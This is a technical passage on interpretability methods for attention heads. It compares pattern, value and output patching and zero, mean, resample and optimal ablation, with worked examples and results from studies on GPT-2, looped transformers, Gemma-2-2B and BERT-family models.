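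The interaction can also make an output patch miss a head. Suppose a sixth head gives more weight to whichever half of the text favours the right answer. In the clean run, A has values of +1 and three quarters of the weight, and B has values of −1 and one quarter. The corrupted prompt swaps the two halves, so their values and weights swap too. The head writes +0.5 in both runs, and an output patch does nothing. Patching only the pattern or only the values lowers the output to −0.5, because it combines weights from one run with values from the other, a mismatch that neither prompt produces. A large pattern effect therefore doesn't show that a head carries the difference between two prompts, and the output patch is a useful check.

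Gradient-based estimates miss interactions of this kind. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced as a fast approximation to activation patching, treats the model as linear around one run and estimates the effect of every patch from that run's gradients. For the fifth head, clean-run gradients would correctly estimate zero effect for patching the pattern or the values alone, but the sum of those estimates would miss the full effect of replacing both.

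Interactions can be small. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), an early study that intervened on attention weights, measured gender bias in GPT-2 and several other models. It compared prompts such as "The nurse said that" with versions that named a man or a woman outright. The indirect effect was the change in bias when the team kept the original prompt but gave a component its activation from the altered one. For attention weights, this is a pattern patch. The direct effect was the change when they altered the prompt but held the component fixed. The two added up to roughly the total effect, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in a nonlinear model. However, the direct effect covers every other route through the model, not just the values that a head reads, so this result doesn't show that weights and values inside a single head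 rarely interact.

### Predicting a different answer for each patch

Pattern and output patches are hard to compare if both only raise or lower the same score. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, avoided this by building prompt pairs in which each patch should produce a different answer. They studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, to learn what makes those layers do different things in different loops.

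Wu and colleagues studied small models that read a list of arrows between ten nodes, a starting node and a number of steps, and had to name the node at the end of the walk. Each node had exactly one arrow out and one arrow in. The models had two layers of four heads each, and ran both layers six times to answer an eight-step request. The researchers then froze the weights and trained a linear map that altered the model's internal state so that a seventh loop would advance the walk by one more step. They patched heads during this seventh loop.

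Each test used two graphs. In the donor run, the model has reached node C, and the arrow from C leads to D. In the receiving run, the model has reached node A, and the arrow from A leads to B, so the answer is B if a patch does nothing. The receiving graph also has an arrow from C, but it leads to E. Patching in the donor's attention pattern should make the head attend to C's arrow but read its destination in the receiving graph, giving the answer E. Patching in the head's output from the donor run should carry over the destination already read there, giving the answer D.

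For each model, the team used a separate set of graphs to choose one second-layer head, then patched that head at the answer position. They kept only pairs with three distinct answers, in which both unpatched runs had correctly read the current node and the next one. This left about 3,960 of 5,120 candidate pairs in the first model. Averaged over three models, the pattern patch produced E in 77.8% of cases and the output patch produced D in 80.9%.

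They repeated the test in Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model. Each prompt had ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" and asked who held the letter after eight steps. They lightly fine-tuned the model on requests of one to four steps, then trained a linear map to extend this to eight steps. They patched 16 heads from three layers in the last of the model's four loops. The donor and receiving prompts shared the first seven transfers from the donor's starting person and differed at the eighth. The 256 prompt pairs were new, and they were not filtered by whether the model answered correctly.

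| Patch into the receiving run | B (unchanged) | D (donor's answer) | E (rerouted) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pattern, selected heads | 37 | 0 | 182 | 37 |
| Output, selected heads | 5 | 240 | 7 | 4 |
| Values, selected heads | 221 | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| Pattern, comparison heads | 251 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Output, comparison heads | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pattern from the wrong loop | 137 | 3 | 0 | 116 |

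The pattern patch produced E in 71.1% of cases and the output patch produced D in 93.8%. Patching comparison heads from the same layers changed almost nothing. The wrong-loop control is a better test for damage because it disrupted nearly half of the answers. It never produced E, so an unsuitable pattern alone does not explain the 182 rerouted answers.

The table also shows that the pattern and the values interact. Patching either one alone never produced D, but patching the output, which combines them, produced it 240 times. This would be expected of a head that reads a single arrow. The destination stored with C's arrow differs between the two prompts, but that difference has no effect unless the head attends to that arrow.

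### Moving the steering effect between runs

Wu and colleagues next tested whether attention patterns could carry the effect of the linear map itself. They ran each prompt with the map (steered) and without it (unsteered), and swapped the patterns between the two runs.

In Ouro, the unsteered model got none of 256 eight-step requests right, and the steered model got 251. Patching the steered patterns of the 16 heads into the unsteered run raised its score to 248. Patching unsteered patterns into the steered run lowered its score to zero. The unsteered run still scored zero when patched with only the steered values, with steered patterns in the comparison heads, with patterns from the wrong loop or with patterns from an unrelated graph. For this task, the selected patterns were therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for the steering effect.

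Patching had a less complete effect in the small models, where the team patched the patterns of all four second-layer heads at the answer position. Putting the steered run's patterns into the unsteered run raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, about 37% of the way to the steered run's 99.7%. Putting the unsteered patterns into the steered run lowered its accuracy to 68.1%, removing about half the gap. The patterns therefore account for part of the effect, and the rest must depend on other parts of the internal state. Results also varied between models. In one, patching a single head raised accuracy from 68.3% to 89.4%, close to the 93.8% reached by patching all four.

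A second linear map made the extra loop advance by two steps instead of one. Giving the one-step run the two-step run's attention patterns raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%, and the reverse patch raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. In the first model trained, the corresponding figures were 45.4% and 60.9%.

In another test, the team disrupted the heads' attention with queries from a different starting node, then restored the heads' clean outputs. In the small models, restoring the selected head repaired 74.0% of the resulting errors, while restoring a comparison head repaired 0.5%. In Ouro, restoring the 16 selected heads repaired all 249 errors, and restoring comparison heads repaired none.

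The selection of models and heads limits how far these figures generalize. The team picked the three small models because their intermediate answers sometimes advanced by one step and sometimes by two, and picked each head for how well its pattern patch worked on the discovery graphs. The Ouro results come from a single fine-tuned model.

### From focused heads to diffuse ones

Wu and colleagues do not report attention entropy, but their heads probably behave like the selector. The predicted answers assume that a head picks out one arrow, and the head has to weight the arrows unequally to find the answer. Every node is the destination of exactly one arrow, so an even average over all the destinations would contain the same ten nodes on every graph. The 16 heads in Ouro could each have a somewhat broader pattern and find the answer jointly, but a uniform pattern would be the same in both runs,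 so patching it would have no effect.

The logic of the experiment applies to diffuse heads, although the percentages do not. For a content-averaging head, patching the pattern would have no effect, but patching the output would. For a reweighting head, both patches would have the same effect because its values are the same in the two runs. Neither kind of head would produce a third answer like E.

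A comparable test for a diffuse head needs prompts that change both the weights and the values, and predictions of amounts instead of words. Suppose the donor run puts three quarters of the attention weight on half A of the positions, with values of +1 in A and −1 in B. The receiving run puts three quarters of the weight on half B, with values of +3 in A and −1 in B, so its own output is 0. A pattern patch should raise that output to 2, an output patch should raise it to 0.5, and a value patch should lower it to −0.5. If each unit of output adds one unit of logit difference, these predictions are easy to tell apart. Scoring only the model's chosen answer would lose most of this information, since the pattern patch and the output patch both push towards the same answer.

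## Choosing what replaces a removed head output

Ablation is practical for open-ended text because it needs no matched second prompt, but the experimenter must still choose a replacement for the head's output. The usual choices are zero, an average, the head's output on an unrelated prompt, and a constant fitted to do as little damage as possible. These replacements may move the output by similar distances when the head averages four independent sources, but when it averages 400, one replacement can move the output ten times as far as another.

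### Four replacements

In every method, the experimenter overwrites the head's weighted sum z, as in an output patch.

Zero ablation sets z to zero. Kadem and Zheng credit it to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most removals made little difference. It needs no reference data. Like any other replacement, it must be applied to z rather than to a slice of the layer's output. GPT-2's standard code joins the z vectors of all the heads in a layer and projects them together, so no slice of the output belongs to a single head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program that zeroed such a slice. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the program's scores for the 144 heads correlated at only 0.057 with the scores from zeroing z, and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

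Mean ablation replaces z in the test run with its average over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces z with the head's output on one prompt drawn at random from that set, and the experimenter usually repeats this with several draws. Patching in the output from a corrupted run is similar to resample ablation, except that the experimenter chooses the other prompt to match the test prompt.

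Li and Janson (2024) proposed a fourth method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Optimal ablation replaces z with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, on average over the task's prompts. No formula gives this constant, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

None of these four replacements contains information about the current prompt, so Li and Janson call them total ablations. They prove that no total ablation has a lower average loss than the optimal constant. A random replacement, such as a resampled output, amounts to using many constants in turn, and their average loss can't be lower than the loss of the best one.

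### The reference prompts and positions

Miller and colleagues point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the parts of a head's output that vary across the reference set. If every reference prompt is an English sentence whose next word is a name, the average output can still encode that the text is English and that a name comes next.

A reference set that is too narrow can hide a head's effect completely. If the experimenter averages the four example heads' outputs over clean prompts only, each mean equals the head's clean output, and mean ablation changes nothing. The prompts in the reference set therefore have to differ in whatever feature the experimenter wants to remove. Beyond that, the set's composition may matter little. For the indirect object task, Li and Janson computed means over ordinary prompts and, separately, over prompts with random, distinct names. The average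 loss from ablating one component was 0.0405 with the first set and 0.0412 with the second.

The experimenter must also decide whether to average the head's outputs at each position separately or pool all positions into one mean. This matters for diffuse heads because their outputs often depend on position. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the text so far, and the start-of-text marker has a value of 1 while all other tokens have 0. The head writes 1/n at position n, which later layers could use as a position signal. Position-specific means preserve this signal. A mean pooled over the first 100 positions replaces every output with about 0.05, which lowers the output at position 2 from 0.5 and raises it at position 100 from 0.01. Pooling increases the average squared change at each position by the squared distance between that position's own mean and the pooled mean.

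Position-specific means are less reliable at late positions when prompts differ in length. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 samples, but few prompts reached the last positions. At the final token of the longest prompt, the mean would be that prompt's own activation, so the ablation would remove nothing. They therefore used a separate mean for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt and one shared mean for all later positions. For resampling, they truncated the other prompt if it was too long and padded it on the left if it was too short.

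### How far each replacement moves the output

Let z be the head's output on a prompt drawn at random from the reference set. Let m be its mean and s² its variance, which is the average of |z − m|². If a constant c replaces z, the expected squared change is

average of |z − c|² = |m − c|² + s²,

because z − m averages to zero and the cross term disappears. Zero ablation uses c = 0, and mean ablation uses c = m. Resample ablation uses an independent output z′, whose own deviation from m adds a second s². The expected squared changes are therefore:

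- zero: |m|² + s²
- mean: s²
- resample: 2s²

Of all constants, the mean changes the head's output the least. The optimal constant changes it at least as much, but does less harm because later layers are less sensitive to that change. Li and Janson show that the mean is optimal if everything after the head is linear and the loss is squared error.

Resampling is equivalent to averaging over a single reference prompt. If the experimenter estimates the mean from k reference prompts, the expected squared change is s²(1 + 1/k), which falls from 2s² at k = 1 toward s² as k grows.

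Now suppose that the head gives the same weights a₁, …, aₙ on every prompt, and that the values at different positions are independent, each with variance σ². The variance of a weighted sum of independent values is the sum of their variances times the squared weights, so

s² = σ²(a₁² + … + aₙ²) = σ²/N,

where N is the effective number of sources. The variable part of the output shrinks as attention spreads, because independent differences cancel in the average. The mean m does not shrink.

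For example, let |m|² = 1 and σ² = 4, with equal weights:

| Sources | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, independent | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 400, independent | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 400, correlation of 0.1 between any two | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

With four sources, zero and resample ablation move the output by the same amount. With 400 independent sources, the squared change under zero ablation is 101 times that under mean ablation, and almost all of it comes from removing m. Ranking heads by zero ablation will therefore tend to place such a head much higher than ranking them by mean ablation. The choice between mean and resample ablation matters less here, because both changes are very small.

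### Values that vary together

The last row of the table shows where the argument stops. If any two values have a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

s² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

As N grows, s² approaches ρσ² instead of zero. With 400 sources and a correlation of 0.1, s² is 0.41, about forty times what it would be if the values were independent.

Values often vary together in real text. In a French document, the value at almost every token could have a small component that marks the text as French. Averaging 400 values cancels most of what is particular to each word but preserves the shared component in full. The same applies to topic and style. Diffuse heads are well suited to collecting such information, so independence is least plausible for the most useful diffuse heads.

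In the content-averaging head, for example, each value is +1 or −1, and the two are equally common over the clean and corrupted prompts together. If the values were independent, s² would be 1/100 = 0.01. But the head writes +0.5 or −0.5, so s² is 0.25. If the +1s and −1s are placed at random within each prompt, any two values have a correlation of 0.24.

The reweighting head breaks the other assumption because its weights change between the two prompts. Its values stay the same, so σ² is zero and the formula would give s² = 0, but the actual s² is again 0.25. An experimenter therefore can't infer s² from how broadly a head attends, but can measure it from the outputs saved to compute the mean.

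### The four example heads

Here is how far each head's output falls on the clean prompt when the reference set is half clean and half corrupted:

| Head | Zero | Mean | Resample (two equally likely results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | 1 | 1 | 0 or 2 |
| Constant | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Content-averaging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| Reweighting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

Zero and mean ablation give different results only for the constant head, which has the largest drop of the four heads under zero ablation and no drop under mean ablation. The other three heads have a mean output of zero over this reference set, so the two methods are equivalent for them.

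Resample ablation and mean ablation give the same average drop for every head whenever the measure is linear in the head's output, as the logit difference roughly is. The averages differ when the measure penalises large errors more than proportionally, as KL divergence does, because resampling sometimes inserts strong evidence for the wrong answer.

A resampled output, however, is always a vector that the head actually writes, while a mean may not be. The selector writes only +1 or −1, so its mean of 0 is as artificial as zero ablation. The content-averaging head also has a mean of 0, but it would write 0 on a text with equal numbers of +1 and −1. Taking the mean is less likely to produce an unnatural vector for a head that already averages.

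### How much the replacements disagree in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect object task. They ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers separately and measured the damage by KL divergence. As a reference, they also replaced each component's activation with its value on the same prompt with different random names. They regard this counterfactual patch as the best of the earlier methods where it is available.

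| Replacement | Average damage | Median component's damage, relative to optimal | Rank correlation with the counterfactual patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 1 | 0.907 |

The factors of 3 to 10 compare zero, mean and resample ablation each with the optimal constant. Among these three older methods, the average damage differs by at most a factor of 1.4. Methods with similar averages can still rank components differently, and zero ablation's ranking was much less like the counterfactual patch's than the other methods' rankings were.

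To explain the excess damage, Li and Janson distinguish two effects of an ablation: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts information that misleads it. Suppose a classifier depends entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is removed and the classifier gives each answer equal probability, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead holds its value from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. Since the optimal constant also carries no information about the prompt, they attribute all damage beyond what it causes to spoofing.

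They found a similar gap for circuits when they searched for sets of 1,000 connections, out of 32,491, that could reproduce the model's behaviour with all the others ablated. The best set's loss was 62% lower with optimal constants than with means, and 88% lower than with resampled activations. But a replacement that does less damage makes any circuit look more complete. Constants fitted to the indirect object task can also supply information that all its prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it.

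Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found no general advantage for optimal constants. They used one fast search method with different replacements and measured how far the resulting circuits were from GPT-2 small's behaviour on the indirect object task, where 0 is a perfect match. Circuits found with counterfactual patches scored 0.03, compared with 0.29 for means and 0.30 for optimal constants. They expected this result because the test also used counterfactual patches. On a small model that they had trained to contain a known circuit, counterfactual patches did worst. They scored 0.73 out of 1 for identifying the right connections, compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants. The paper also reports that optimal ablation becomes too slow as models grow.

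### Damage from the size of the change

An ablation can do damage simply because it moves the residual stream a long way at a sensitive point. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* by ablating whole blocks, instead of single heads, in image classifiers. Their main model, MambaVision-T, mixes attention with another kind of layer.

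They first compared mean and resample ablation on 50,000 images. A resampled output should move the residual stream about √2 times as far as a mean does, since the squared distances in the derivation are 2s² and s². Resampling lowered accuracy significantly more than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none. The two methods ranked the blocks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so in this model resampling mostly increased the damage without changing which blocks looked important.

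As a control, they then took the difference between a block's mean and its actual output, shuffled its entries, and added the result at the same place. This changes the output by the same distance as the real ablation but in a different direction. Averaged over MambaVision-T's blocks, the accuracy losses from the real ablation and the control differed by at most 0.05 percentage points. However, ablating a single block in this model lowered accuracy by only about 0.34 points on average, which left little room for a difference. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention to mix positions, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control in a single layer.

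The shuffled control would be useful for zero ablation of a diffuse head, where removing a large m changes the activations a lot, whatever m represents. But the control can be too harsh. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4, possibly because shuffling put large numbers into entries that are normally small.

### Faithfulness scores

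Circuit studies often report a faithfulness score, the share of the full model's logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. They replaced the outputs of the other heads with their means at each position, taken over about seven prompts per sentence template, with three different names in each prompt.

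Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with small variations. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and scores rose steadily as the reference set for the mean grew. If larger changes do more damage, both results fit the formula s²(1 + 1/k) for the expected squared change when the replacement is a mean over k prompts. The expected squared change is 2s² for resampling (k = 1), 1.14s² for a mean over seven prompts, and close to s² for a very large reference set.

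Other variations had larger effects. Ablating connections between components instead of whole components, while keeping to the circuit's token positions, gave a median score well above 100%. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. An average of 87% therefore does not mean that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on a typical prompt.

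They also examined a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because it was compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. This requires an even average over the text, which suits a content-averaging head. One connection into this head carries nothing useful except position information, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation of this connection therefore changes nothing, but zero ablation removes the position information and the model fails.

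An earlier study had counted this connection as part of the true circuit and penalized three search algorithms for missing it, although all three used resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the true circuit as well, and had all three algorithms search over connections, each algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the replacement partly defines the task. A researcher who wants the indirect object circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name next should use zero ablation, while one who takes that for granted and asks only how the model picks the right name should use mean ablation.

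### A reversal in Gemma-2-2B

In a small independent experiment on Google's open model Gemma-2-2B in 2026, the choice between zero and mean ablation determined whether a head appeared to matter. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in layer 12 responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find out which head caused this response, the experimenter ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences, each ending in a repeated token.

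| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 looked like the feature's main source. Under mean ablation, the head did not support the feature at all, and no head changed the feature by more than about 14%. The two methods agreed on head 6, whose removal lowered a different feature by about 30% under both.

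The experimenter concluded that the apparent circuit was an artefact of zeroing, but head 3's constant output suggests another explanation. The means came from the test sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 detects repetition, it could write much the same signal every time, and the mean would preserve that signal. Averaging over similar sequences without a repeated token would help decide between the two explanations. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include resampling, so it shows that such reversals occur but not how common they are.

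### Whether a constant output counts

The main objection to zero ablation is that it creates an activation that never occurred in training. Huang, who used zero ablation throughout, acknowledges that part of a measured effect could come from this mismatch. The objection is stronger for diffuse heads. In the example with 400 independent sources, m has length 1 and the typical deviation from it is 0.1, so zero is ten standard deviations from the head's usual output, compared with one standard deviation when there are four sources.

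Replacements other than zero can also produce unfamiliar activations. Li and Janson argue that a model's internal activations nearly determine one another, so replacing any one of them creates a combination that training never produced. A resampled output is natural in itself but may be inconsistent with the activations around it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports unfamiliar activations across a wide range of interventions. They can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual directions, or pernicious if they activate pathways that the model does not normally use. It is hard to tell which is happening because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes, nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

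Defenders of zero ablation can reply that a head's constant output can still determine the answer. Suppose the rest of the model favours the wrong answer by 1.5 and a head always adds 2 towards the right one. The model answers correctly only because of that head, yet mean, resample and optimal ablation all assign it no importance. Real heads also have constant parts. Every head in GPT-2 adds a learned bias to its values, and because the attention weights sum to one, this bias reaches the head's output unchanged under any attention pattern.

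The problem with this reply is that the location of a constant can be arbitrary. An engineer could subtract 2 from the constant head's output and add 2 to a bias elsewhere in the same layer. The model would compute the same answers, but the drop from zero-ablating the head would fall from 2 to 0. Mean, resample and optimal ablation would give the same results before and after the edit. Zero ablation therefore measures both what the head contributes and how training happened to divide a constant among components.

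This difficulty is less serious if the output is constant only on the reference set. A head that writes +2 on every sentence that calls for a name, and nothing on other text, is responding to its input, and a broader reference set can show this. If only one prompt in ten calls for a name, the mean output is 0.2, so mean ablation lowers the output by 1.8 on those prompts. If the head writes +2 on all kinds of text, a fixed bias could replace it.

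### Zero ablation on open-ended tasks

A suitable reference set is not always available. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied heads that become active during training for step-by-step reasoning. They used zero ablation to see what happens when a group of these heads stops working. They also argue that mathematical problems and their long solutions vary too much in length, meaning and stage of reasoning to give a faithful mean. For example, a position-specific mean at the thousandth token would average the start of one calculation with the end of another.

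Their third reason is weaker. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they mean-ablated five reasoning heads and, separately, five heads active only in the original model. Ablating either set lowered the score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from about 60 to about 50, so mean ablation barely distinguished them. But the two sets may be about equally important, so a method that separates them isn't necessarily more accurate.

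Under zero ablation, the same model's AMC score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads. Removing heads associated with trivia questions reduced its scores on all four benchmarks to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the trivia heads lowered the AMC score only from 81.9 to 79.5. The smaller model may need these heads for everything, or zeroing them may have left it unable to write coherent text. Mean ablation of the same heads would have been informative even with an imperfect reference set. Park and colleagues interpret large drops only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, and leave resample and optimal ablation for later work.

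Zero and mean ablation can also have similar effects on mathematical tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both for the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K. Zeroing them lowered the score by 40.6 points and mean-ablating them by 36.3, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the data. On arithmetic, the losses were 60.2 and 55.4 points. This similarity suggests that most of the damage comes from losing the part of the heads' output that varies between prompts, the only part mean ablation removes.

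## Replacing the pattern with an average or uniform one

Mean ablation removes everything in a head's output that varies between prompts. Some of that variation comes from which positions the head attends to, and some from the values at those positions. To isolate the first part, an experimenter can give the head the same attention pattern on every prompt but still use the current prompt's values. This tests whether the head's attention pattern needs to depend on the particular input. Like other ablations, it works on ordinary text.

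### Building a fixed pattern

The usual choice is the average pattern. The experimenter runs the model on many texts, records the head's weight aᵢ on each source position i, and averages each weight over the texts to get āᵢ. The result is a valid attention pattern because averaging keeps the weights non-negative and their sum equal to one. In a model that reads from left to right, the average also gives zero weight to later positions, since every recorded pattern does.

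The average is also the fixed pattern with the smallest squared error. For any fixed pattern p,

average of |a − p|² = |ā − p|² + average of |a − ā|².

This identity, applied here to attention weights, is the same one that makes the mean the least disruptive constant output. The second term is the variance of the pattern across texts, and this error remains whichever fixed pattern is used.

An experimenter can instead average the scores and then apply the softmax once. Li, Tai and colleagues call this the sharp mean in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026). It is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of each weight across texts and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a head divides its weight 0.98 to 0.02 between two sources on one text and 0.5 to 0.5 on another. Averaging the weights gives 0.74 and 0.26. Averaging the scores gives geometric means of 0.7 and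 0.1, which rescale to 0.875 and 0.125. A source that gets almost no weight on some texts therefore ends up with much less weight under the sharp mean than under an average of the weights.

For texts of 4,096 tokens, an average pattern has about 8.4 million weights, one for each pair of a reading position and a source. Li, Tai and colleagues compress it into a position-only pattern made from two lists of 4,096 numbers each: a preference α(j) for each source position j, and a preference ρ for each distance. The weight from position i to source j is proportional to exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j)). The first list can represent an attention sink at the start of the text, and the second a preference for recent tokens. The compression changed their trained models' perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, by less than 0.014%.

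The uniform pattern gives each of the n readable positions a weight of 1/n. It requires no data, but it removes even the parts of a pattern that are the same on every text. A head that always reads the previous token has an effective number of sources of 1, but its pattern doesn't depend on the text. Replacing that pattern with the average leaves it unchanged, while replacing it with the uniform one spreads the attention evenly over all n positions.

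The names of these interventions can be misleading. For example, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) uses "mean-ablate" for giving heads uniform attention, which keeps the current values and so is not mean ablation of outputs.

### The four example heads

Here is how far each head's output falls on the clean prompt when the averages come from equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts:

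| Head | Average pattern | Mean ablation of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Content-averaging | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reweighting | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The selector's average pattern splits the weight equally between the +1 source and the −1 source, so its output drops to 0. The reweighting head's average pattern gives every source 0.01, so its two halves cancel. A uniform pattern produces the same four drops.

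Only the content-averaging head gives different results in the two tests, because its function depends on this input's values but not on weighting some of them more than others.

### Constant patterns in BERT and its successors

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) used a method they named PAPA to apply average patterns to whole models. They tested BERT and two later models of the same kind, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes. For each task, they averaged each head's patterns over the training texts and used that average on every input. They moved the token that marks a sentence boundary to a fixed place to make positions more comparable. They then trained a small classifier on the frozen model's activations. With every pattern constant, scores on six language tasks fell by an average of 8% relative to the same set-up with ordinary attention.

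An 8% loss is hard to judge without knowing how the model would do with no attention at all. Hassid and colleagues also set every attention weight to zero in the smaller RoBERTa. The table's last column gives the share of the performance gap between zero weights and ordinary attention that the average pattern preserves.

| Task | Ordinary | Average pattern | Zero weights | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
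| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Named entity recognition | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

The scores have only two decimals, so the shares are rough where the gap is small, but the tasks still differ a great deal. Finding names in a text requires information from neighbouring words, and a fixed pattern supplies nearly all of it. When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a fixed pattern loses most of what attention contributed, although the score falls by only 0.09.

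Hassid and colleagues also fixed only some of the patterns. For each head, they trained a mixture of the ordinary and average patterns, then fixed the patterns of the heads whose mixtures gave the least weight to the ordinary one. Fixing half of the patterns usually lowered the score only slightly and sometimes raised it. Fixing all of them lowered the scores of stronger models more than those of weaker ones.

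Performance also fell more on predicting hidden words, the task used to pretrain BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Their log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5. Hassid and colleagues think these models are too specialised in this task to adapt to the change. As support, they cite ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task and whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting hidden words to begin with, so its performance also had less room to fall.

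### Fixing patterns during training

Li, Tai and colleagues fixed attention patterns to reduce training compute, and also measured which heads can function without selecting their sources. They trained a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads on web text. Halfway through training, they recorded every head's pattern on 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens and selected the 36 heads with the lowest pattern variance. They gave each of these heads its average pattern, in a form that depends only on position, then trained the model, including the fixed heads' values and output projections, for another 2,500 updates.

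The selected heads were mostly in the early layers, and their attention was unusually diffuse. Their average normalised entropy was 0.837, compared with 0.678 for unselected heads weighted to match the selected heads' distribution over layers. At the positions measured, this is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over roughly 800 sources for the selected heads and 230 for the unselected ones. The selected heads gave 19% of their attention to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the others.

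Part of this difference follows from the selection rule. The variance of a head's pattern equals

average of 1/N − (ā₁² + … + āₙ²),

where N is the effective number of sources on each text. A head with N = 100 on every text can't have a variance above 0.01, however its weights move. The selector's variance is 0.5 and the reweighting head's is 0.0025, which is 200 times lower. Yet an average pattern lowers the reweighting head's output by half as much as the selector's. Ranking by variance would therefore place the reweighting head among the safest to fix.

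When Li, Tai and colleagues fixed one head at a time, variance had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the resulting drop in performance. The correlation was still 0.54 after they controlled for layer and entropy, so variance carried information beyond spread.

Selecting heads by KL divergence from the average pattern worked worse than selecting them by variance. After further training, fixing the quarter of heads with the lowest KL divergence raised perplexity by 1.07%, compared with 0.67% for the quarter with the lowest variance. KL divergence registers proportional changes in small weights, so the reweighting head scores 0.13 nats and the selector 0.69, a ratio of about 5 instead of 200. The worse perplexity suggests that most of these changes had little effect on the loss, unlike those in the reweighting head.

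### Immediate cost and cost after further training

The cost of fixing heads depends heavily on how many are fixed at once and on how much training follows:

| Heads fixed, selected by variance | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| One at a time, at the midpoint (average) | 0.058% |
| 36 together, at the midpoint, measured immediately | 5.09% |
| The same 36, after 2,500 more updates | 0.67% |
| 36 together, at the end of training | 8.17% |

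If the degradation from replacing each head's pattern separately added up, replacing 36 patterns would cause about 2.1% degradation. Replacing them together caused more than twice that. One likely reason is that some heads can compensate for one another, as in an OR arrangement. Another is that replacing the patterns of early heads changes the residual stream from which later heads compute their values, so those values differ from the ones in the original run.

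Further training removed most of the initial increase in perplexity and changed which set of heads did better. A set chosen for its small effect on the residual stream initially raised perplexity by 4.14%, compared with 5.09% for the low-variance set. After training, the increases were 0.79% and 0.67%, respectively.

The performance drop after training is therefore weak evidence about what a head did before the intervention. Li, Tai and colleagues also fixed the same heads to four other patterns, including one with random positional preferences. With a quarter of the heads fixed, the final drop was between 0.66% and 0.78% for all five patterns, because the rest of the model had learned to work with almost any fixed pattern.

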